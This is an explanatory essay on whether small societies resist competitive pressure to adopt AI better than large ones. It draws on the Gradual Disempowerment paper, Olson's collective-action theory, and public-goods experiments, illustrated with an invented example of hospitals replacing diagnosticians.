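# Does group size govern the ability to resist pressure to adopt AI?

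## What is AI adoption pressure, and why might small societies resist it better?

AI adoption pressure is the disadvantage a person, firm or government faces by keeping humans in a role while rivals use AI instead. It can push a firm to automate even when its managers, staff and customers would all prefer to keep people, because firms that have already automated can undercut it. Some writers on AI risk believe that small societies can resist this pressure better than large ones, since fewer people have to agree on what to do. The economist Mancur Olson made an earlier, related argument in 1965 that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interest.

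### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the pressure to adopt AI could leave people with less influence over economies, states and cultures, even if no AI rebels or seizes power. It argues that these systems now serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, through votes, boycotts and strikes, and partly because the systems cannot run without people. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and soldiers and police can refuse an order. Both checks on government weaken once machines do the work. The paper's nearest existing parallel is the oil state, which gets its revenue from oil and so has less reason to listen to its citizens.

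A hospital might keep doctors to read scans and tissue samples while the other hospitals in its region give that work to AI. The rivals' software reads scans through the night. Running a second copy takes only computing power, while a second radiologist takes years to train, and the hospital pays social security contributions on the radiologist but not on the software. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground in these conditions, possibly until they can no longer compete. This includes firms that use AI, because a hospital that buys the same software but has a doctor check every result will still be slower than one that skips the check.

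The expectation of automation is itself harmful. Medical students who think software will soon read every scan choose another specialty, and hospitals that think so stop paying for training places. Some years later, a hospital advertises for a diagnostician and finds nobody to hire, whether or not the software became good enough to justify the change. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment and describe a loop in which less training makes automation more necessary, which makes training seem even less worthwhile.

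The hospital might then turn to the law or public opinion for protection, but the paper's most distinctive claim is that both will be shifting in favor of automation. Firms that make money by replacing people can spend it on lobbying and advertising. The automated hospitals could press the legislature to drop a requirement that a doctor sign each diagnosis, and could persuade patients that human reading is slow and old-fashioned. If they succeed, they earn more and can lobby harder. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades spent money to influence both policy and culture.

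Organizations can also face pressure to adopt AI for work it cannot do. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that managers see plausible AI output, conclude that the software has replaced the skill needed to produce it, and stop hiring. They save money immediately, but when something breaks, they find they have lost the people who could understand an unfamiliar failure. Rohde draws mostly on studies of software development and extends the argument to other trades by analogy, so applying it to medicine is conjecture, though reasonable because doctors train by apprenticeship.

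Some readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* accept that there is pressure to adopt AI but doubt that it would cause humanity as a whole to lose control. They argue that companies run by AI would still have shareholders, who would collect the profits and decide how to spend them, so the danger is extreme concentration of power among a few humans. The objection has some force because the paper explains little about how owners would lose their purchasing power. But a town that wants to keep its hospital's diagnosticians faces the same rivals whether the gains go to shareholders or to machines.

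### How far adoption has gone

*Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a two-year study by the polling company Gallup and two American non-profits, in which 28% of US employees said they used AI at least weekly. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they have spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, though most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

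The main American source on business adoption is a Census Bureau survey that asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the results, puts the share at 24.6% of all US businesses for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. The share in health care and social assistance was slightly higher, at 27.6%. That sector includes far more than hospitals, and a clinic that uses AI only to draft letters counts as a user, so the figure is weak evidence of how widely AI is used to read medical scans.

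Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent rounds of the same survey and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, against 21% to 24% in every size class below 50. A firm with eight employees may have no use for the software yet, and the size of a firm differs from the size of the society that makes rules for it, so this gap should not be taken as evidence that small groups resist better.

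Businesses also report that AI has had little effect on employment so far. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports Census Bureau survey results on how AI had affected businesses' total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, a much higher share than in the Census survey, probably in part because the Census question about AI use covers only the previous two weeks and goes to many tiny firms. Nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives predicted that AI would cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

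These answers predate most of 2026, and adoption has risen since. Even so, they suggest that the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe is still largely a forecast. Most firms use AI alongside their staff or not at all, and few societies have had to decide whether to forbid AI from replacing workers when it was already doing so.

### The case for small societies

The claim that size matters came up in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a main subject. Responding to the passage about economic power spilling over into politics and culture, one commenter wrote that resistance "gets easier the smaller the society is". The commenter argued that coordination gets harder with every party added, and that a small group of founders with a shared culture that values human work would be less exposed to the culture that AI produces. The commenter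 added that even if nearly everyone in their home country had lost control, a small group could leave and set up somewhere else on their own terms, as migrants have done many times. The commenter had space colonies in mind, and expected their founders to make them as small as they could.

Only the point about coordination is about group size itself. A shared culture depends on how alike people are, and a village split between two churches may have less of it than a nation of five million. Leaving to start a new society works partly because the people who go already agree on the question that would be hardest to settle. A large movement of like-minded people would have the same advantage if it had somewhere to go.

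Another participant replied that colonies able to survive without Earth were decades away at best. The commenter answered that this would change if humans lost control gradually, because AI would speed up the building of colonies while people still commanded resources and could leave. The other participant agreed that AI would speed up the work but argued that colonies that depend on AI to exist would run the same risk as the society they had left.

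This last reply seems right, and it applies on Earth as well as in space. Suppose that an island's only clinic keeps its human doctors but buys its scanners, record system and drugs from companies run largely by AI. The islanders have kept one role for humans, but they still depend on decisions that no human on the island can influence. How much this matters depends on what a society must buy from outside, and being small usually doesn't reduce that need.

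Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects nearly the opposite of what the commenter does. He complains that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as if no feedback could slow the slide. He argues that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, and his examples come from whole countries and industries. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and American screenwriters more recently struck for rules on AI. He expects AI to create two hostile camps, one that lives off the AI economy and one that has lost work or autonomy to it. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the mere anticipation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect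 its development.

Jedlička makes no claim about size. But if he is right, a large population does not prevent resistance and might even encourage it, since a big country has more displaced people and more unions and parties ready to organise them. He also notes that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier generations. Hospital diagnosticians fit that description well. His evidence that resistance succeeds is weaker. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. A large society may well produce an angry movement without ever adopting a rule restricting AI.

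### What a society can refuse, and two ways to fail

A political unit is a body that can make rules binding on its members, such as a town, a state, a country or a federation. Collective refusal is a decision by any group, binding or voluntary, to forbid or limit a use of AI. Refusals can take different forms. A county could forbid its hospitals to use AI for diagnosis. It could allow the software but regulate it, for instance by requiring a doctor to approve each result. Or it could deny planning permission for a data centre, a warehouse of computers that run AI. Blocking the data centre spares the county the noise and the demand for electricity, but it doesn't help the diagnosticians, because the hospitals can send their scans to computers elsewhere. Any count of local victories over AI should therefore distinguish between these kinds of refusal.

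The hospitals need a rule even if they all want to keep their doctors, because part of what they want is a public good, a benefit that reaches every member of a group whether or not that member helped to provide it. The good in this case is a regional supply of people who can tell when the software is wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping human diagnosticians costs each of ten hospitals 2 million dollars a year more than the software would, and that each hospital that keeps them produces a benefit worth half a million dollars to every one of the ten, itself included. If all ten keep their doctors, each receives 5 million in benefits for its 2 million, a net gain of 3 million. If one hospital drops out, it saves its 2 million and loses only half a million in benefits, so it ends up with 4.5 million. This is called free riding, which means enjoying a public good without helping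 to provide it. Every hospital has the same incentive to drop out, and if all ten do, each ends up with nothing instead of the 3 million it would have gained.

In this example, a hospital gains 1.5 million dollars a year by dropping out, so a larger annual fine would remove the temptation. But the ten hospitals, or the voters of the region, would first have to agree on the fine, and some would want exemptions. Someone would also have to check whether the doctor who approves each diagnosis actually looks at the scan. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Agreeing on a rule and complying with it make up the internal problem of resistance, which the commenter's point about coordination addresses.

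The ten hospitals could also face competition from an eleventh, an hour's drive away across the border, where the rule does not apply. It would use the software, charge less and draw patients away from all ten, and the region could not fine it. Even if all ten agreed to the rule and honestly followed it, they could lose money until the voters repealed the rule or the hospitals closed. The external problem is surviving competition from those who never agreed to the rule. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same problem among countries, where some might give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their institutions answerable to people. The most powerful economies could then be the ones whose populations have the least control.

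In a smaller political unit, it might be easier for members to agree but harder to deal with competition from outside. If the region shrank to a single town with two hospitals, their directors could easily settle the matter between themselves, but more of their competitors would be outside the town.

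## When does Olson's argument about group size hold?

The directors of a town's two hospitals could probably settle over lunch whether to keep their diagnosticians. The commenter on LessWrong thought that every added party makes a common position harder to reach. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, gives a different reason for small groups' advantage. He argues that a large group will fail to act even when its members already agree on what they want and how to get it.

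### Why large groups fail to act

Olson takes his model from competitive markets. The firms in an industry would all earn more if they all produced less, because the price would rise. But a small firm that cuts its output alone hardly moves the price, so it loses sales and gains almost nothing. Every firm therefore keeps producing, and profits fall across the industry. Firms face the same problem when they need to pay lobbyists to win a tariff. The tariff would help every producer whether or not it paid, and no single firm's contribution would decide the outcome, so each firm has a reason not to pay.

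The argument assumes that people are rational and mostly self-interested. Olson uses the nation state to answer the objection that loyalty or ideology might lead people to contribute anyway. A state can appeal to patriotism and often to a common language or religion, and it provides law and order that everyone needs. Yet Olson points out that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions.

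Group size matters because it affects each member's share of the benefit. Call the value of a public good to the whole group V, the cost of providing it C, and one member's fraction of the value F. That member gains by paying the entire cost if F × V is greater than C. When n members benefit equally, F is 1/n, so it falls as the group grows. Whether F × V also falls depends on how V changes, and much of the later criticism of Olson concerns this point.

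In the invented example of the ten hospitals, V is 5 million dollars a year and F is a tenth, so a hospital that keeps its doctors spends 2 million to gain half a million and is better off letting them go. If one company owned five of the ten, each hospital where it kept the doctors would cost it 2 million and bring its five hospitals a combined gain of 2.5 million. The company would therefore keep the doctors at all five without an agreement with anyone.

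Olson calls a group privileged when at least one member would gain by providing the good alone, as this company does. The company nets half a million dollars for each of its hospitals, while each of the five independent hospitals spends nothing and gains 2.5 million. Olson describes this as the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggests it helps explain why large countries seem to carry more than their share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. The region also ends up with too few diagnosticians, because doctors at the independent hospitals would have been worth more to the region than they cost.

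In an intermediate group, no member would provide the shared benefit alone, but the group is small enough that each member can notice whether the others are contributing. If one of three hospitals dismisses its doctors, the other two will see the effect and may dismiss theirs. The first hospital may foresee this and keep its doctors. Olson says that such a group may or may not get what it wants, and that we cannot tell which from theory.

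A latent group is so large that nobody notices or reacts when one member stops contributing, so that member has no reason to continue. Olson considers it certain that such a group will not provide itself with a public good unless something else induces its members to contribute. "Certain" is probably too strong, since laboratory groups of up to 100 people have provided public goods much as small groups do, according to *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*.

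No fixed number of members separates intermediate groups from latent ones. Whether members notice each other's contributions depends partly on the information they have. Olson accepted that a group can publish each member's contribution, but he knew of no group that had done much more than that to make contributions noticeable. A public register of which hospitals use software to read scans might turn a latent group of hospitals into an intermediate one.

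Larger groups also cost more to organise in total, though not necessarily per member. Members have to find one another, bargain over who pays what, and usually hire staff, and they must meet some of these costs before they get any of the good. A group that has already organised for another purpose avoids most of this expense. Olson therefore gives three reasons why larger groups do worse: each member's share of the good is smaller, a few members are less likely to find it worthwhile to buy the good between them, and organising costs are higher.

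As evidence, Olson cites a study by the sociologist John James, who found that the subgroups that took action in a large bank averaged 6.5 members, compared with 14 for those that did not. Subcommittees of the US Senate averaged 5.4. These figures suggest that small groups get more done. They also show that a very large society can hand its decisions to a very small group, since the Senate was legislating for a country of about 150 million people.

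### Coercion and selective incentives

Olson thinks large groups act only when their members have a separate reason to contribute. He calls this a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether the member helped. A penalty severe enough to make contributing the better choice is coercion. Labour unions used coercion when they made membership a condition of employment.

The American Medical Association relied more on rewards. Olson describes how it helped members defend themselves against malpractice suits, published journals they needed and held conventions where they learned about new techniques. Doctors joined partly for these services, and the association's political power was a by-product. It could spend more than 4.6 million dollars on a campaign against compulsory health insurance. So if software threatens diagnosticians' jobs, they may already have an organisation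 ready to resist, even though doctors joined it for reasons unrelated to AI.

Other workers would have more trouble. Olson's later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), notes that educated and skilled workers usually have better access to selective incentives than low-paid ones. This gives some support to Jedlička's suggestion that the skilled workers now under threat may be good at organising. The entry also explains that the unemployed rarely organise because they cannot make membership a condition of employment and have no shared workplace to picket. Workers who want a rule against replacement therefore have a strong reason to organise before they lose their jobs, because they will then lose many of their means of organising too.

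A political unit can already coerce its members. It can tax people to pay for inspectors and fine a hospital that breaks the rule, which gives each hospital a private reason to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* similarly explains that governments pass laws forcing people to pollute less because a person may have no reason to do so when others' restraint cleans the air anyway. Olson's theory doesn't imply that a country of 300 million will comply with a law less reliably than a town of 3,000. Large countries may have more trouble enforcing laws, but showing that would need a different argument.

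Olson's thesis applies more directly to the campaign for the law. The law would benefit everyone who wants human diagnosticians, including those who gave no money and attended no meetings, so each supporter is tempted to leave the work to others. A large population could want the law and be able to enforce it, yet never get it because nobody paid for the campaign.

Voting is a partial exception that Olson discusses in a footnote. He quotes Samuel Johnson, who thought that the English who wanted their exiled royal family back would not give twenty shillings for it, but "if a mere vote could do it, there would be twenty to one". Voting takes so little effort that many people don't take the effort into account, and Olson thought that signing a petition was similar. He allowed that the older theory he was attacking, in which groups pursue their common interests, could be correct if it considered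 only voting. A large electorate might therefore easily pass a referendum on AI in hospitals once the question was on the ballot, but supporters would still need somebody to draft the measure, hire organisers and pay for advertising.

### What happens to the cost when more people join?

Whether Olson's claim about group size holds depends on the jointness of supply of the good the group wants, meaning the degree to which the good costs the same however many people share it. Pizza has none, because twice as many diners need twice as much, while a lighthouse has a great deal.

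Olson's argument holds if the cost of providing the benefit rises with membership. Suppose that a contribution costs a member c and produces a total benefit worth v, which all n members divide equally. Each member gets v/n, so a self-interested member contributes only if v/n is greater than c. With v = 50 and c = 1, a member of a ten-person group gets back 5 and contributes. In a group of 50, the member would only break even, so contributions stop. In a group of 100, the member would get back half of what they paid, so nobody contributes, even though each contribution would still produce 50 times its cost for the group.

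Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, illustrate Olson's argument with a university department whose members share computer terminals. A terminal costs $500, and whoever buys one must let everybody use it. In a department of ten, the buyer's own access improves by a tenth, so she will buy only if full access is worth more than $5,000 to her. In a department of 100, it would have to be worth more than $50,000. They accept Olson's logic for goods like this, but they had to invent the sharing rule because most goods that people use up are ones an owner can keep for herself.

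By contrast, lobbying for a tax loophole may cost the same whether one company uses it or a thousand do. Oliver and Marwell stress that the relevant cost is the one the campaigners bear. Cleaning up pollution costs more when there are more polluters, but the people who campaign for a clean-up law don't pay for the cleaning. Similarly, a law that requires a doctor to read every scan would cost more in a region with more hospitals, but its supporters would pay only for the campaign.

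With full jointness, each member gets v instead of v/n, so the number of other beneficiaries no longer affects the decision. Size can then help, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone who cares enough and has enough money to pay. If each person independently has a chance p of being such a person, the chance that a group of n contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Oliver and Marwell imagine computer users who want their institution to join an international network, where one user must pay the whole fee. They set p at 0.01, which makes the chance about 10% among 10 users, 63% among 100 and nearly 100% among 1,000.

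Olson admits in another footnote that a large group could get a little of a public good if the cost stayed constant while millions of people joined, but he calls the case "surely empirically trivial". This seems wrong for laws, since high jointness is common when groups want something from a government. His further claim that the group would get far too little of the good is more plausible. Each new member adds to the good's total value, but the person who pays for it has no reason to take the newcomers into account. A donor who wants safe diagnosis for her own family might fund a campaign for one inspector when the region would benefit from twenty.

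The formula gives the chance that somebody is willing and able to pay, which differs slightly from the chance that somebody does. Olson mentions that several willing members might each wait for another to act, though he doubts they would keep making this mistake for long. The formula also doesn't help when the cost exceeds what anyone would pay. In the hospital example, each hospital gains half a million however many others share the benefit, so the good is fully joint. But the good costs 2 million, so no independent hospital pays for it, whether the region has ten hospitals or a thousand. Jointness removes the disadvantage of size but doesn't prevent free riding. Oliver and Marwell also conclude that the obstacle is the high cost of the good, not the number of people who share it.

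The calculation also assumes that p is constant, but a national campaign usually costs more than one in a town because it has to reach more voters and persuade more legislators. Suppose that p therefore falls in proportion to population, from 0.1 in a group of 10 to 0.01 in a group of 100 and 0.001 in a group of 1,000. The chance of finding somebody to pay is then 65%, 63% and 63%, so the advantage of size almost disappears. Large populations have an advantage only to the extent that campaign costs grow more slowly than population.

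Oliver and Marwell also cite evidence that collective action is more common in larger groups. Seymour Spilerman found that a larger Black population made riots more likely in American cities in the 1960s, and that nothing else appeared to matter. J. W. Scott and M. El-Assal found that only the number of students at an American college significantly predicted student protests and other unrest there. These results are evidence against the claim that large groups never act. But organizing a demonstration is much easier than establishing a rule, and a demonstration on a large campus needs only a small fraction of the students.

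Many goods lie between the pizza and the lighthouse, because each additional user leaves slightly less for the others. Economists call this rivalry in consumption. Suppose a contribution is worth v/n^b to each of n members. With b = 1 the members divide a fixed benefit, and with b = 0 they lose nothing when others join. For any b above zero, v/n^b falls below the cost of contributing, c, once the group is large enough, and contributions stop. So Olson's strongest claim, that a sufficiently large group provides nothing at all, holds even with slight rivalry.

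In practice, "sufficiently large" may mean very large. With v = 50 and c = 1 as before, contributions stop at 50 members if b is 1, at 2,500 if b is a half, and at 6.25 million if b is a quarter. If b is a tenth, the limit far exceeds the world's population. A law that protects human diagnosis probably has low rivalry, since one patient's protection takes little away from another's. A fund to retrain dismissed diagnosticians has high rivalry, because each new claimant reduces what the others can receive. By Olson's argument, a voluntary fund would have much more trouble attracting contributions than a campaign to pass the law.

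### When groups campaign against each other

A campaign to restrict AI will usually face a campaign against the restriction. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, model this kind of contest. Society must choose one of several options, and each group wants a different one. Each member decides how much time or money to contribute, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total contributed by all groups. Members take everyone else's contribution as fixed and weigh their own against the slightly better chance of winning it brings, so they free ride, as Olson expected.

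The prize can be public, private or a mixture. Every member of the winning group enjoys a public prize in full, such as a shorter working day. Members must divide a private prize, such as an extra billion dollars for a health programme. Esteban and Ray also let the burden of each extra hour of effort rise as a member does more. For example, a fifth evening of campaigning in a week may be much harder to give than the first. They measure this by an elasticity, the percentage by which the burden of one more hour rises when the hours already given rise by 1%.

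If this elasticity is above 1, the larger group is more likely to win even when the prize is entirely private. If it is lower, the larger group still has the advantage as long as the public share of what each member would receive is at least 1 minus the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.6, for example, a prize that is two-fifths public is enough. The larger group has this advantage because it needs fewer hours from each member, and a person's first hours are easier to give than later ones.

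The table applies Esteban and Ray's equations to a group of 40 competing against a group of 10. Everyone in both groups values winning the public prize equally, while the private prize is a fixed sum that the winning group would divide among its members.

| Rise in the cost of one more hour when hours given rise by 1% | Chance that the group of 40 wins a public prize | Chance that it wins a private prize |
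|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 39% |
| 1% | 67% | 50% |
| 2% | 72% | 61% |

Olson's result appears most clearly at the top right, where effort has a constant cost and the prize is private. With an elasticity of 1 and a public prize, each member of the larger group does half as much as each member of the smaller one, yet the larger group does twice as much in total. A group can therefore succeed even when its members free ride. John Chamberlin argued in 1974 that, if the good was public, the total could rise while individual contributions fell. Esteban and Ray's main addition is that this can also happen with private goods.

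A larger group can win more often and still leave its members worse off. Esteban and Ray find that members of larger groups do better on average when the prize is purely public, but worse when it is purely private, because more people share it. Dismissed workers competing for a fixed compensation fund might therefore prefer to keep their group small, even if a broader alliance would be more likely to win.

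It is reasonable to assume that each further contribution is harder to make than the last when people give time, since there are only 24 hours in a day, or when they cannot easily borrow and must cut their own spending to give more. Esteban and Ray therefore expect campaigns among poorer people to involve large groups, and richer interests, which give money instead of time, to form narrower ones. A software company with a large cash reserve may find its tenth million dollars of lobbying almost as easy to spend as its first.

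The model assumes, less plausibly, that the first bit of effort is almost no trouble. Even a small contribution requires a supporter to learn about the campaign and find out how to help. When a private prize is divided among a million people, each person's stake may be too small to justify this trouble, in which case nobody joins. A public prize reduces the problem, because the stake doesn't shrink as the group grows, but each person's effect on the outcome still does. Olson may therefore be right about very large groups whose members care only slightly, even if Esteban and Ray are right about moderately large groups whose members care a lot.

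### Laws and voluntary abstention

The case for large groups applies to passing a law, not to voluntarily abstaining from AI. A larger group is more likely to include an organisation determined enough to pay for a campaign, and the resulting law binds every hospital. But a hospital that voluntarily keeps its diagnosticians pays for its own doctors and binds nobody else. If the arrangement collapses when a single hospital defects, every hospital has to keep its promise, which becomes less likely as the group grows. If each hospital had a 90% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would is 81% for two hospitals, 35% for ten and about 3 in 100,000 for a hundred.

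Olson draws a related distinction between inclusive and exclusive groups. Inclusive groups, such as people who lobby for a law, usually welcome new members, because one member's benefit doesn't reduce another's. His example of an exclusive group is firms that restrict their output to raise the price. They want as few rivals as possible, but they need nearly every remaining rival to take part, because one outsider can expand and take the customers that the others give up. Hospitals that agree to avoid software are in much the same position.

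Olson makes an exception for outsiders whose costs rise steeply as they expand, since they do less damage. Hospitals used to have some protection of this kind, because a hospital that wanted to take its neighbours' work had to find more radiologists. Software weakens this protection because it is easily copied. A hospital still has a limited number of beds, but a company that only reads scans could serve the whole region.

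Firms might instead promise to abstain only if nearly all the others do. When a critic suggested a similar scheme, Olson replied that if the agreement can go ahead without one member, that member does better by refusing to sign and enjoying the result. If it needs every member, each can hold out for a bribe. His argument seems right for a hundred competing firms but may be too pessimistic for three or four. In a group that small, some hospitals might want to keep their doctors and fear only being the last to do so. A conditional promise would remove that fear, but it wouldn't stop a rival that prefers to automate whatever the others do.

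### A few sellers against many people affected

Olson's theory also suggests that the companies selling the software will oppose restrictions most effectively. If a few companies sell it and millions of people work alongside it or receive diagnoses from it, each company has a large stake in the outcome and each worker or patient has a small one. The economist Vilfredo Pareto, whom Esteban and Ray quote, made this argument decades before Olson. In his example, a measure costs a thousand people one franc each and gives one person a thousand francs, so that person will work hard for it while the thousand barely resist.

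The American lobbying records that Olson used fit this prediction. Of 1,247 organisations in an index of registered lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Most trade associations were small. Of 421 in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers had no comparable organisations, and Olson calls them the "forgotten groups" who suffer in silence. Hospital patients probably belong on the list too, since few people think of themselves as patients for long enough to join an organisation.

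However, Olson argues that an industry has the greatest advantage on questions that matter mainly to itself, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, because it may be the only organised side. On questions that divide a whole country, it has to face labour unions and other large organisations. The business community as a whole is also a latent group, and it had failed to stop the growth of welfare legislation and progressive taxation. If Olson is right, companies that sell diagnostic software would find it easier to win an obscure exemption from a rule than to defeat a popular rule in an open fight.

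Oliver and Marwell doubt that small numbers are the source of this power. They argue that the wealthy get what they want because they are wealthy and know one another, and that among groups with equal resources the larger ones often do better. The two explanations are hard to separate for an industry of a few rich companies, but the difference matters for a small society, which has few members but isn't rich. If power comes mainly from money and connections, an island of 5,000 people gains very little from being small when it faces a large software company.

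In an appendix written in 1971, Olson argued that a jurisdiction can be too small or too large for a particular public good. If many of the benefits go to people outside its borders, it will provide too little, because it has no reason to count them. A county that pays to train diagnosticians who later work all over the country is too small in this sense. If only a minority of its citizens benefit and everyone pays, the majority may vote the good down even when it is worth more than it costs. A fishing region that wanted to keep human pilots in its harbours might lose such a vote in a national parliament. Olson concluded that a government's boundaries should match the people who benefit from a good, and that both thorough centralisation and the greatest possible decentralisation were unsatisfactory.

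## Do larger groups cooperate less in experiments?

Economists have tested Olson's theory by paying people to play versions of a game in groups of two to 1,000. If Olson is right, members of a large group should keep their money when contributing brings them almost nothing back. The results depend on what else changes when the group grows.

### One round of the public goods game

In the standard public goods game, each member of a group receives the same sum of money and privately decides how much of it to put into a common account. The experimenter increases the money in the account and divides it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. The marginal per capita return (MPCR) is what each member gets back when one member contributes one unit of money. A member who starts with z and contributes b ends the round with:

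payoff = (z − b) + MPCR × (the sum of everyone's contributions)

The MPCR must be below 1, or a selfish member would gain by contributing. It must also be above 1/N, where N is the number of members, or contributions would make the group poorer. Between these limits, each member earns most by keeping everything, although they would all earn more if everyone gave everything.

*Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which each player received 120 euro cents per round. In one version, groups had 8 members and each cent contributed paid every member 0.25 cents (an MPCR of 0.25). If all 8 keep their money, each ends with 120 cents. If all contribute everything, each receives 0.25 × 8 × 120 = 240 cents. But only 30 of those 240 cents come from the member's own contribution, so contributing costs each member 90 cents whatever the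 others do. A member who keeps the 120 cents while the other seven contribute everything ends with 330.

In another version, the group had 100 members and the MPCR was 0.04. If everybody contributed, each member would receive 480 cents, twice as much as in the group of 8. However, a member who contributed 120 cents would get only 4.8 cents back from that contribution, so contributing would cost 115.2 cents. A lone free rider would end with about 595 cents.

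The invented example of the ten hospitals has the same structure. A hospital spends 2 million dollars to keep its doctors and gets half a million back, so the MPCR is 0.25. With full jointness of supply, the MPCR stays at 0.25 when more hospitals join, and each contribution produces more in total. If the hospitals have to divide a fixed benefit, the MPCR falls as their number rises. Anyone designing an experiment on group size has to choose between these cases, and the choice largely determines the result.

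### Adding people without reducing the return

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of 4 and 10. They found that larger groups contributed less when the marginal per capita return (MPCR) fell as the group grew, but that group size alone had no clear effect.

Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton later calculated the average contributions from the original data in *Cooperation in small groups* (2015). Groups of 4 with an MPCR of 0.75 gave 50% of their money, while groups of 10 with an MPCR of 0.30 gave 29%. A contribution produces three times its cost in both versions, so this comparison matches Olson's case, in which more people share a fixed benefit. With the MPCR held at 0.75, groups of 4 gave 50% and groups of 10 gave 46%, a difference that could easily be chance. With the MPCR held at 0.30, groups of 10 gave 29% and groups of 4 gave only 13%.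 Isaac and Walker did not treat this last difference as an effect of group size, but it is statistically significant in the test Nosenzo and colleagues used.

Ten people are hardly a large group in Olson's sense, so Isaac, Walker and Williams tested groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (1994). They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students. Because no laboratory could seat 100 players and paying them would have been expensive, students in most of the experiments logged on over several days and earned up to three points towards their course grade. With an MPCR of 0.30, groups of 4 gave 18% on average, groups of 10 gave 26%, groups of 40 gave 44% and groups of 100 gave 40%. With an MPCR of 0.75, the average was between 38% and 44% at every size.

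The software recorded a contribution of zero for anyone who missed a round. In the later rounds, between 35% and 45% of players in groups of 100 missed a round, compared with as many as 60% in groups of 4 with the low MPCR. Some of the small groups' low contributions may therefore come from students who lost interest. But Isaac and colleagues also ran three experiments in which groups of 40 played for cash in a single sitting. These players gave even more than those who played for course credit, so the use of course credit does not explain the large groups' contributions.

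One possible explanation is that larger groups have more to gain. Each student had 50 cents to allocate per round. With an MPCR of 0.30, if everyone contributed everything instead of nothing, each member would earn 10 cents more in a group of 4 and $14.50 more in a group of 100. This can't be the whole explanation, because with an MPCR of 0.75, contributions didn't rise with group size even though the gain rose from $1 to $37.

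Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, found a similar effect outside universities. They recruited 1,110 people from the general population to play online in groups of 10, 40 and 100, with an MPCR of 0.30. A group ten times as large was 10% more efficient, according to the summary of their published dataset. Efficiency rose because contributors gave more, not because a larger share of people contributed. This limits what the result implies for AI, since keeping human diagnosticians is often a yes-or-no decision, and greater enthusiasm among hospitals that already employ them would not give a region more doctors.

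The largest groups tested so far had 1,000 members, who made daily decisions online. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda et al., 2019) found that they behaved almost exactly like groups of 100. But the experiment had only one or two groups of each size in each condition, so it is weak evidence that size makes no difference.

### When each contribution returns almost nothing

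An MPCR of 0.30 is high for a large group. With 100 members, every euro contributed produces 30 euros for the group as a whole. Olson was concerned with contributions that nobody would notice, and testing those requires a much lower MPCR. Isaac and colleagues tried 0.03 in groups of 40. Contributions fell quickly, and in the one group that played for cash, nobody gave anything in the final round.

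The 2019 paper by Weimann and colleagues, the published version of *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, reports the fullest test of this case. The experiments involved 5,160 participants in 14 versions of the game. To form groups of up to 100, the researchers connected laboratories in Bonn, Duisburg-Essen, Göttingen and Magdeburg, and players could watch the other rooms on a silent video link. Each group stayed together for ten rounds. After every round, players learned the average contribution but not who had given what. The table shows five of the versions, each played by eight groups. Nine of the 16 groups of 100 actually had between 89 and 99 members.

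| Group size | MPCR | Payoff per member if all contribute | Average contribution | First round | Last round | MPCR − 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 240 cents | 26.9% | 41.8% | 12.6% | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 144 cents | 12.0% | 25.3% | 4.5% | 0.010 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 576 cents | 30.6% | 41.9% | 18.3% | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 480 cents | 22.8% | 39.1% | 7.7% | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 240 cents | 13.4% | 32.1% | 3.7% | 0.010 |

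Groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.04 gave 22.8% of their money and groups of 8 gave 26.9%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson's prediction fails. They are right that contributions did not vanish, but the comparison favours the large groups because their members could earn twice as much by cooperating. In groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02, members could earn 240 cents by cooperating, the same as in the groups of 8, and they gave half as much as the groups of 8 did.

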